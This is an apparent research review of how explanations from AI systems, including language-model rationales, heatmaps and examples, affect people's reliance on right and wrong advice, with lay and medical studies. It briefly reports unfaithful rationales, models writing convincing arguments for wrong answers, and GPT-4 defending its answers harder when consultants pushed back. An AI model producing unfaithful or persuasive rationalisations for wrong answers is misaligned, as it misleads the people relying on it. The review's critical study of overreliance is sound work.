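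Feature attributions seem to have made the first of these routes harder to take. In the biographies, the highlighting was on the text itself, and one participant described scanning the coloured words instead of reading on. When shown a bar chart of weights for age, education and occupation, people often could not tell whether the weights were reasonable, and deferred to the AI. In five of the eight income cases where someone gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, the participant said they had only a weak sense of the answer. Examples appeared beside the case and were easier to ignore. People also learned from them. One participant recognised a type of art venue that appeared in the biographies of two professors, and rightly rejected the AI's answer of "teacher".

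The examples were most useful as a sign that the AI was unreliable, because they showed whether it had been right about similar people. When the AI was wrong, participants still reached the correct answer 20 times out of 23 if it had also been wrong about both examples, but only 9 times out of 33 if it had been right about both. So the examples helped people reject bad advice when they happened to reveal a weakness in the AI, but could wrongly reassure them when they did not. Copying the true answer of the most similar case would have been right only 63% of the time on incomes and 60% on professions, so participants must also have judged which examples to go by.

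The study had no group that saw recommendations without explanations, so the drop with feature attributions may be partly or wholly the effect of seeing a wrong recommendation. Comparing the two kinds of explanation is more informative, since both came with a recommendation. But the cases where the AI was wrong were somewhat easier among those shown with examples, as people working alone had got 38 of these right, against 31 of those shown with attributions. The participants were few, highly educated and mostly used to machine learning, and the researchers call the figures exploratory. They also note that Wang and Yin (2021) found feature attributions better than examples at helping people rely on an AI appropriately. Studies use different sorts of examples, and many do not show the AI's past mistakes.

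### Wrong explanations for right recommendations

An explanation can do harm even when the recommendation is right, and splitting results by whether the recommendation was right misses this. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, which most people cannot do without some instruction. One group had no help. The others received the AI's advice alone, with correct explanations, or with incorrect ones. The researchers studied what happens when the advice is right but the reasons given for it are wrong, and they tested people again after taking the AI away.

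People who had seen incorrect explanations were worse at classifying buildings on their own afterwards, and they more often gave flawed reasons for their answers. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, by analogy with psychology research on how misleading information distorts memory. These people also performed worse while they still had the AI's help.

Following a correct recommendation counts as a success in every measure of reliance, even when the person accepts it for a bad reason. But an explanation that teaches people to look for the wrong features could weaken the knowledge they later need to judge a building without the AI, or to notice when the AI has misjudged one.

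## Do explanations written by language models inform or persuade?

Unlike feature weights or highlighted words, a rationale gives reasons to accept the recommendation, often including facts that were not in the question. This could help people judge better, since they can check the facts and see whether the conclusion follows. It could also persuade them by sounding knowledgeable, whether or not the recommendation is right.

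Chatbot users see rationales constantly. Kim and colleagues note that language models rarely answer without supporting details, probably because people prefer longer responses and developers train the models on those preferences.

### Does a rationale describe how the model reached its answer?

Language models' explanations are often unfaithful to the process that produced the answer. Kim and colleagues cite five studies that found this, and three in which researchers could easily manipulate the explanations, for example to make a model rationalise incorrect information. A model can also write a convincing explanation when given only a problem and an answer, and Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues found in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* that such explanations can make a wrong answer look correct. Some models now display a reasoning trace, which is text they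 generate before the final answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that people use these traces to decide whether to trust answers that aren't guaranteed to be correct. Generating a trace before the answer does not guarantee that it is faithful, and Kim and colleagues stress that faithfulness is extremely hard to evaluate, even for a model's developers.

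Many users assume that rationales are faithful. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while answering factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Nine believed that its responses described, at least partly faithfully, how it had reached its answers. Some believed this partly because the responses showed step-by-step working, and others partly because they included citations. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea. One said that ChatGPT had merely been trained to produce text that looks like an explanation, because people find that useful.

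When a reader finds no fault in a faithful rationale, that is some evidence that the model reached its answer in a sound way. The evidence is much weaker if the model could have written an equally good rationale for the opposite answer.

### An experiment with rationales for right and wrong answers

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues gave people rationales for both right and wrong answers. In August 2024 they recruited 320 adults in the United States and excluded 12, mostly for inattention or finishing too fast. The remaining 308 each answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The questions came from children's books of odd facts, and the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

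Participants saw answers from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with a rationale, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. Every participant saw all four combinations for both right and wrong answers. To produce the rationales, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to each question was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct, and ChatGPT argued for both. The researchers say these responses were similar to what ChatGPT wrote when they just asked it the question.

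| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 points |
| With rationale | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 points |
| With rationale and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3 points |

(The discrimination scores follow from the other two columns.)

Discrimination is negative in the first row because the questions made wrong answers seem more plausible than right ones. People who saw only Theta's answer therefore followed its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

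Rationales made people follow the AI's answers more often, by 11 percentage points when the answer was right and about five when it was wrong, but Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. People already followed so many wrong answers without rationales that there was less room for an increase. With an AI that is right half the time, equal increases would leave accuracy unchanged. Overall accuracy was 44.5% with the answer alone and 47.7% with a rationale.

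Participants' ratings suggest that they could not tell a good rationale from a bad one. On a seven-point scale for how well Theta had justified its answer, rationales for right answers averaged 5.52 and those for wrong answers 5.51. When Theta was wrong, adding a rationale reduced how often participants wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%. It also made them more confident in their own final answers, even though more of those answers were wrong.

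*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found in a study of 257 medical students that explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment on screening competition entries in which narrative explanations increased compliance with the AI without improving decisions.

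### Sources and contradictions

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources were the only addition that made people follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. With sources but no rationale, accuracy across all the questions was 52.6%. Adding a rationale undid part of the benefit, as people followed 68.2% of the wrong answers with sources alone and 76.9% with both.

In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the sources. Others found an answer more credible simply because it came with links, even if they hadn't read the sources, and 29 said they had rejected answers without links.

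Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. This difference may overstate the benefit of reading sources, because people chose whether to click, and more careful people may have done better anyway. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that poor or invented sources would presumably not help and might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

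Contradictions within a rationale also helped some people notice errors. Of the 12 rationales for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. Participants followed the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its rationale contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. With no rationale, the figure was about 73%.

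About seven in ten people still agreed with the answer when its rationale contradicted itself. This comparison is less secure than the one for sources because the researchers did not add the contradictions themselves, and the three questions where they appeared may have differed from the others in other ways. The rationales date from mid-2024. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer such signs that an answer may be wrong.

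### Length, confidence and argument

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) varied the style of a language model's explanations in experiments with 301 participants. Longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, according to Koch's summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026).

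Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that people average 70% confidence in right answers and 60% in wrong ones. If longer explanations raise these figures to 80% and 70%, people become more confident in both, but the gap that could help them tell right answers from wrong ones is still ten points. Greater confidence does not always lead to greater reliance, but someone who feels sure of an answer has less reason to check it.

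Koch suggests that people take length and fluency as signs of expertise. Readers may also overrate their own understanding, since it is hard to tell whether they have understood an explanation or just read a fluent one. In an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025), which Koch also describes, people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence the AI expressed, and this persisted after the AI was removed.

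The amount of text seems to matter in open argument as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI was better than ordinary people and elite debaters at changing people's views on policy issues. It led the strongest human group, coached debaters, by 4.1 percentage points. That lead collapsed when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and writing speed, even though its conversations lasted as long as before. This suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from the volume of material it produced. It does not show that the AI misled anyone, because more facts and arguments can be a good reason to change one's mind.

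Questioning a language model may only produce more arguments for its original answer. Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who tried to validate the output of GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Its replies defended the original answers more intensely as the consultants pushed back harder. Walsh recommends that employees check a model's output outside the chat, as some participants in Kim and colleagues' study did when they opened the sources.

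### More correct decisions without better discrimination

The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues tested rationales with a more accurate AI, which was right on 75% of the cars. The researchers predicted that people would use the rationales to inspect the AI's reasoning, and so follow more of its right recommendations and override more of its wrong ones. Their main measure, which they call appropriate reliance, is the share of final decisions that were correct.

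Rationales increased appropriate reliance. Among people who saw only the AI's combined verdict, it rose by 2.1 percentage points, from 61.8% to 63.9%. Among those who also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, it rose by 3.8 points, from 63.1% to 66.9%. The combined gain was statistically significant in the preregistered test (p = 0.025, one-sided).

Despite its name, this measure can rise simply because people accept more recommendations. Among people who saw only the combined verdict, rationales increased the share of recommendations they followed by about four points, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. By the d(2p − 1) rule, an equal four-point increase raises accuracy by two points when an AI is right 75% of the time. The actual gain was 2.1 points, so a general increase in acceptance is enough to explain it.

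The rule explains the 3.8-point gain less well. Among people who also saw the separate verdicts, those with rationales followed right recommendations about five points more often and wrong ones only about one point more often, which could mean that the rationales improved discrimination. But each group made only 240 decisions about wrong recommendations, too few to measure a difference of a few points reliably. When both comparisons were combined, the rise in discrimination was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.4). A modest improvement is still possible, but the experiment does not establish one.

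Mishra and colleagues suggest that the rationales did not help people find errors because they gave no new evidence about the car. Participants could already see the photographs and specifications. The rationales described how the AI had supposedly weighed this information, which gave participants no independent way to check the verdict.

The separate verdicts were persuasive for a similar reason. When the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing them led people to follow 80.0% of right recommendations, up from 70.8%, and 75.0% of wrong ones, up from 62.5%. Participants seem to have treated the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same language model and the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Accuracy on these cars rose by 3.8 points, while discrimination, the gap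 between how often people followed right and wrong recommendations, fell from about eight points to five.

When the two verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference to what people did. Each rationale supported only its own verdict, so even participants who saw them got no explanation of why the verdicts differed.

### The "Persuasion Paradox" and its revision

Small studies can easily seem to prove that rationales mislead people, as the article on the visual-puzzle experiments shows. Its first version used the term "Persuasion Paradox", which suggests that rationales convince people without helping them. In the revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Cohen, Feng and colleagues instead emphasise that the best form of support depends on the task.

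People who saw a rationale replaced the AI's wrong answer with the correct one in 16.2% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability that the AI assigned to each option. The revision keeps both figures but reports that the differences in this measure, called error recovery, were not statistically significant across the four groups with AI support (p = 0.055). The differences in how often people followed the AI's right answers were not significant either (p = 0.21).

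With 20 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, the two percentages amount to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. A real difference could easily go undetected in a study this small, so a p-value of 0.055 does not show that rationales and probabilities work equally well. But the two percentages were also the lowest and highest of the four groups, and picking out the extremes makes a chance difference look larger.

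The two groups also used different AIs. One group saw answers and rationales from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, and the other saw answers and probabilities from DCNet, a neural network trained on this kind of puzzle. One AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's, so even a significant difference between the groups would not have shown that the rationales caused it.

The puzzles had eight possible answers, so some people may have rejected the AI's wrong answer and chosen another wrong one. A low recovery rate therefore does not mean that people followed the AI in all the other cases.

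The experiment in which the same people saw the AI's answer first and then an explanation is a more direct test. Cohen and colleagues split those results by whether the AI was right. When it was wrong, participants were 33.7% accurate both before and after seeing the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. These figures combine the results for rationales and heatmaps, and the study was small. There is no sign that explanations helped people find errors, though the results don't show that explanations led people to make more.

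It is also unclear whether showing probabilities is a better alternative. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered difficult medical questions with help from a language model, and some also saw one of three displays of the model's uncertainty. Accuracy was 65.7% without a display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one, and the differences were not significant. The researchers suspect that the displays did not improve accuracy partly because language models are often overconfident. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, ChatGPT-5 frequently assigned a very high probability to a wrong answer. People who saw those probabilities scored 47.0%, about the same as the 48.5% scored by people with AI-only support.

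### When rationales helped

The same LSAT experiment provides the clearest evidence that rationales can inform people. People who saw the rationales accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones.

People also scored higher with ChatGPT-5's rationales (72.5%) than with explanations written by a person (55.5%), which Cohen and colleagues took from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. One possible reason is that a researcher had deliberately written plausible arguments for the wrong answers, while ChatGPT-5 generated rationales for answers it had selected, and these may have contained flaws that readers could see. Cohen and colleagues did not test this.

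Cohen and colleagues propose another reason why rationales helped with LSAT questions but not with visual puzzles. An LSAT question is verbal reasoning, so a rationale can set out the steps of the argument in a form the reader can compare with the question. To use a rationale for a visual puzzle, the reader must turn sentences about shapes and positions back into images. This is plausible, but the two experiments also used different language models, so the rationales may have differed in quality.

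The participants were all university students in science and technology, so the study needs repeating with more people and with other kinds of people. Cohen and colleagues also report exactly the same test result for error recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. Further tests support the gain in accuracy (p < 0.001 for the comparisons with the other groups), but it is uncertain whether the improvement in error recovery is statistically significant.

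Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) also found a benefit, in *Knowing (not) to know*. According to Koch, their work shows that explanations can improve people's awareness of what they know and their decisions about what to delegate to an AI, provided the explanations show how the person's reasoning differs from the model's. Koch predicts that explanations of this kind will improve judgment, while those that are merely more fluent will mainly raise confidence. If Koch is right, an explanation of a used car's price would help a buyer more by pointing out rust the buyer had overlooked than by describing more smoothly why the price was fair.

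## Are experts better protected than laypeople?

Most participants in the experiments so far had no special knowledge of the task, so they had little basis for challenging an AI's reasons. A doctor reading an X-ray has years of training to draw on. Researchers have also run many of the best experiments with professionals in medicine.

### How far wrong advice moves doctors

Wrong advice can mislead experienced doctors even when it comes without an explanation. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), radiologists rated mammograms after seeing an AI's suggested rating. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

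Experience therefore made almost no difference to accuracy when the AI was right, but a difference of about 26 percentage points when it was wrong. Even the most experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI was wrong. The figures compare accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made without a suggestion.

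Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, cite two other studies with similar results. In one, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. In the other, on X-rays, bad advice misled radiologists too, though they rejected it considerably more often than doctors from other specialties did. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that evidence of this kind does not establish how large or lasting the harm is, because it comes from single studies or from studies with weak designs.

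### Do explanations rescue doctors from bad advice?

Nagendran and colleagues write that people have traditionally expected explanations to help doctors reject bad advice, but that clinical studies have not clearly confirmed this. They cite a test of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which the researchers deliberately included bad recommendations. Explanations did not help the clinicians reject them.

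Their own experiment tested 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience. For each patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the doctors chose a dose of fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They handled some cases without help. In others they saw doses prescribed by other doctors, doses suggested by an AI, or the AI's doses with a feature attribution.

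The AI's suggestion changed what the doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. Compared with prescriptions written without help, fluid doses shifted by an average of 90 millilitres an hour when doctors saw only the suggestion and 85 when they also saw the explanation. The shift in vasopressor doses was the same in both conditions. The doctors' years of experience had almost no relation to how closely they followed the AI.

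This experiment measured only how much doctors' prescriptions shifted. Doctors do not agree on the best doses for sepsis, so Nagendran and colleagues could not score any prescription as right or wrong. The explanation might have improved some decisions and worsened others without changing the average shift. It was also very simple, and several doctors commented that the factors it listed made no physiological sense, which may be why they gave it little weight.

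A later experiment by the same team included advice that was clearly dangerous. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a monitor, a paper chart and a mannequin as the patient. Each doctor examined the patient and chose the doses. A screen then showed the AI's recommendation, which was either safe or unsafe, with four kinds of explanation, and the doctor could revise the prescription. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctors looked.

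The doctors did not look at the explanations significantly more when the AI's advice was unsafe, which suggests they were not using them to work out what was wrong with it. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. The doctors did look at the AI's screen as a whole more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704, but most of the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself.

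One possible reason is that the doctors had just chosen a dose themselves, so they could spot a recommendation far from that dose without reading the explanations. The eye-tracking data cannot confirm this, since they show where people looked and not what they were thinking. With only 19 doctors, the study could also have missed a real increase in attention to the explanations.

In both experiments, doctors' opinions of the explanations poorly predicted their behaviour. Those who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely in the first experiment or look at the explanations more in the second.

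### Text, heatmaps and the quality of the reasons

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested several kinds of explanation on 85 doctors and medical students. The researchers looked for people who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists, because they expected this group to benefit most from an AI. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. The AI named one possible finding in each, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. For 20 of the X-rays, participants saw only this finding. For the others, they also saw a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the AI's answer, a short text explanation, or both.

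Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people were less accurate with text alone than with a heatmap alone (by 6.2 percentage points) or with both (by 7.3 points). Kayser and colleagues conclude that text explanations lead to overreliance.

The evidence against text explanations is narrower when they are compared with AI-only support. Kayser and colleagues report that text made people about 10% more likely to agree with a wrong finding, but only when the text itself was relatively accurate.

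An explanation can be partly correct even when the diagnosis is wrong. For instance, it may correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Kayser and colleagues had three radiologists rate how much of each explanation was factually correct. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and participants tended to agree with the AI. In another, the AI wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, and its poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake.

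Explanations helped when their quality matched that of the advice. When a good explanation came with a correct finding, or a poor explanation with a wrong one, people who saw both text and a heatmap were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw only the AI's advice. When the quality of the explanation and the advice did not match, people tended to do worse than they would have without an explanation. A doctor at work has no panel of radiologists to tell her whether they match, so explanations help her only if the AI usually explains its mistakes badly.

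Participants still liked the text best. On average, they thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, kept the AI's advice the same and made its explanations worse. Eight clinicians first chose insulin doses for 40 patients without help. Their doses differed from those recommended by a panel of specialists by an average of 1.14 units without help, 1.01 units with the AI's dose and 0.89 units when they also saw an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not significant. The clinicians saw the same patients each time, at least a week apart, so some of the gain may come from practice.

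The researchers then shuffled the explanations for ten cases without telling the clinicians, so that the effect of one factor appeared beside the name of another. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the junior doctors. This suggests that the doctors read the explanations and that those with less experience were less able to disregard explanations that made no sense. But the researchers measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so a doctor who sensibly became less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation would lower the score without choosing a worse dose. The test also included only four junior and four senior clinicians.

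### When annotations helped

Some experiments with doctors have had better results, especially when the explanation marked a place on an image. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 physicians chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Some of the X-rays had marks showing where the problem was. The researchers told the physicians that the advice came either from an AI or from a radiologist.

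The marks improved the accuracy of doctors in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7% (p = 0.042), enough to bring them level with the radiologists. The radiologists improved by 3.4%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). These results don't establish that non-specialists gain more, because the gap between 5.7% and 3.4% is small, and a significant result in only one group does not show that the two groups differ. On the hardest X-ray, the marks seemed to help the radiologists considerably too.

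All of the advice in this experiment was correct, so participants could have improved just by accepting more of it. The gains do not show whether a doctor would notice a mark in the wrong place.

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a more recent trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, that included wrong advice. In it, 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

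When the AI's advice was correct and annotated, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. In those cases, someone who would be right 70% of the time alone would be right about 81% of the time. Yesil gives no figure for how much the annotations added to accuracy compared with the prediction alone, but participants rated the annotated version as more useful.

The trial's main finding was that doctors lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. What appears to be the preprint is titled *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*. The mix of cases may explain part of this result. If an AI is right on 40 scans out of 50 and wrong on ten, a doctor who rejects a quarter of the right advice makes ten mistakes, as many as one who accepts all the wrong advice. With a less accurate AI, overreliance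 could easily become the greater danger, but the trial shows that experts can also do badly by being too sceptical.

### Laypeople and doctors judging skin

The largest of these experiments, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026), recruited 623 members of the public and 153 primary-care doctors.

The laypeople looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence level. Some also saw a heatmap, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read a rationale by GPT-4V, a language model from 2023 that can process images. GPT-4V wrote justifications for predictions made by a separate image classifier.

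The table gives the change in laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points, from what they achieved without the AI.

| What people saw with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Rationales raised overall accuracy the most, but also lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, this means people followed right recommendations 4.8 points more often and wrong ones 6.5 points more often. Rationales therefore did not help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and may have made them slightly worse at it. Overall accuracy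 rose because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. By the same figures, rationales would have made people less accurate than predictions alone if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time.

The rationales rarely mentioned signs that were absent and more often applied a real medical criterion to an unclear feature. In one case the AI mistook a harmless but unusual-looking mole for melanoma, and its rationale cited asymmetry, a recognised warning sign. A layperson looking again at the photograph could easily agree that the mole was lopsided. When the AI was right, laypeople followed even rationales that dermatologists had judged poor.

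The doctors had a harder task, because they looked at photographs of various skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Without the AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever explanation came with them. The rationales helped them least, raising accuracy by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, although that difference was not statistically significant.

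Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that doctors can resist wrong advice, but the test was easy to pass because doctors who are right on about one case in nine have few correct answers to lose. A doctor who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis was also misled, but her accuracy did not change. In the melanoma task, laypeople got about 70% right on their own, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much further.

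The doctors also failed to use much of the AI's good advice. Its predictions were right in about 79% of cases, but the doctors' first choice was right in about 33% with its help. The correct diagnosis was among their three choices in about 60% of cases, so many of them seem to have listed the AI's suggestion second or third.

Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. Because both groups did the same task, this is better evidence that expertise protects people than the contrast between doctors and laypeople.

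However, Xu and colleagues' definition of deference does not separate it from lack of knowledge. They call participants "deferential" if they were right on some cases where the AI was right but on none where it was wrong, and they found more deferential participants among the students. A student who did not know the disease would also fail every case where the AI was wrong, even without deferring. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants did worse on their own, because people who know less will get fewer cases right without the AI and will also fit the definition more often.

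### What expertise supplies

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that Xu attributes the difference to when people form an opinion. In Xu's account, a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a layperson may use the AI's explanation to form an initial opinion.

Suppose a rationale mentions a mole's irregular border. A layperson has no earlier view of the border, so he looks again, finds it a little irregular, and counts this in favour of melanoma. A dermatologist who has already judged the mole harmless has probably seen the border and decided it didn't matter. She can test the rationale's specific claim against that decision. She may change her mind, but only if she has reason to think she misjudged the border the first time.

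If this is how expertise works, explanations should help experts most when they contain claims experts can check. An experiment described by LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich university hospital, fits this prediction. Researchers assigned radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from a language model: a diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. The reasons covered what the image showed, which clinical signs supported the diagnosis and what would rule it out.

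The radiologists did best with the step-by-step reasons, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, according to MCML (2026), a machine-learning research centre in Munich. Part of that gain comes from the AI's diagnosis rather than its reasons. The reasons made the radiologists more likely to notice the AI's errors, whereas those who saw a list of possible diagnoses followed wrong suggestions more often.

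Knowledge of the case, rather than of AI, seems to protect people. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy. Knowing that language models make mistakes gives a doctor a general reason for caution, but not a way to identify which diagnosis is wrong.

An expert also has to form her own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues let some doctors make a diagnosis first and showed others the AI's prediction from the start. Among doctors who received rationales, the share whom the researchers classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's prediction came first. With only about 19 doctors in each condition, this figure is very rough, but it suggests that a persuasive explanation can mislead trained doctors too if they read it before making their own diagnosis.

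## When do explanations help people catch errors?

People who accept a wrong recommendation after reading the reasons for it have often not checked those reasons. Researchers have two main accounts of this. The cue account is that people take the mere presence of reasons as a sign that the AI is competent. The effort account is that they weigh the work of checking against what they would gain from it, and often decide it isn't worth the trouble. Better explanations will mislead people as easily as bad ones if only cues matter, but if effort matters, explanations should help once they make checking easy enough.

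Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) examined the cue account in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but no useful content, such as "the price is too high because the system calculated that it is". Fok and Weld (2023) cite this work in *In Search of Verifiability* as evidence that explanations can raise trust regardless of their quality. In Lai and Tan's experiment, even randomly placed highlights changed what people did.

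*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) examines a related problem, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. A loan officer who has glanced at a chart of feature weights may feel that she understands the AI's reasoning and has nothing left to check.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) provide the main evidence for the effort account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They point out that in many earlier experiments, using the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. For instance, someone guessing the calories in a plate of food saves little effort if the AI lists the ingredients but she still has to guess the calories in each.

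### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes so that they could vary the effort of solving a problem and the effort of checking an answer. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which connected to the start. A simulated AI recommended an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. The main type of explanation was a highlighted line showing the AI's route to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake. The five studies included 731 people, and some reused data from earlier ones.

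The first study varied the size of the maze. Half of its 340 participants saw only the recommended exit, and the other half also saw the highlighted route. On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the route made no measurable difference to how often people followed wrong recommendations. On mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route followed fewer wrong recommendations and, in an exploratory analysis, were also more accurate overall.

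Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce overreliance when they save people a lot of work. But their results don't clearly show that explanations reduce overreliance more in large mazes than in small ones. The reduction for the largest mazes, 1.74 on the scale of their statistical model, falls within the 95% intervals for the small mazes (−1.68 to 2.17) and the medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08). The small mazes also left little room for improvement, because the researchers used only mazes that everyone in a pilot test had solved without help.

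In the second study, the researchers made the explanation harder to use by giving 170 new participants the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on) instead of a line. On medium and large mazes, these participants followed wrong recommendations more often than the people who had seen the line. An exploratory comparison found no difference between people who read the directions and people who had no explanation. This is some evidence against the cue account, which predicts that even an unhelpful explanation will increase reliance. But a list of turns does not look much like a reason, and fluent prose might still act as a cue.

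A small exploratory study then made the AI's mistakes as obvious as possible. On large mazes, 16 people saw a line that stopped when it hit a wall, and 15 saw a line that turned blue from that point on. Nobody in the blue-line group followed a wrong recommendation, but each person saw only three, or about 45 in total. It is also hard to see how this would work in practice, because a system that could detect its own mistakes could withdraw the wrong answers instead of marking them.

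If people weigh effort against gain, a larger reward should make them check more. In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They followed fewer wrong recommendations when the bonus was larger. The highlighted route again reduced overreliance, which makes the earlier result for large mazes more credible.

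The fifth study measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. The 76 participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's recommendation and earning fewer credits for solving it with both the recommendation and an explanation. The first offer for the explained maze was 50 credits. If the participant accepted, the next offer fell to 25; otherwise it rose to 75. After five choices, the offer was close to the amount at which the participant valued both options equally.

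People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones. On medium mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (about two cents) for a highlighted route than for written directions. People evidently value explanations that save them work, but we cannot tell from these choices whether they use the explanations to check the AI.

### A simple rule for checking

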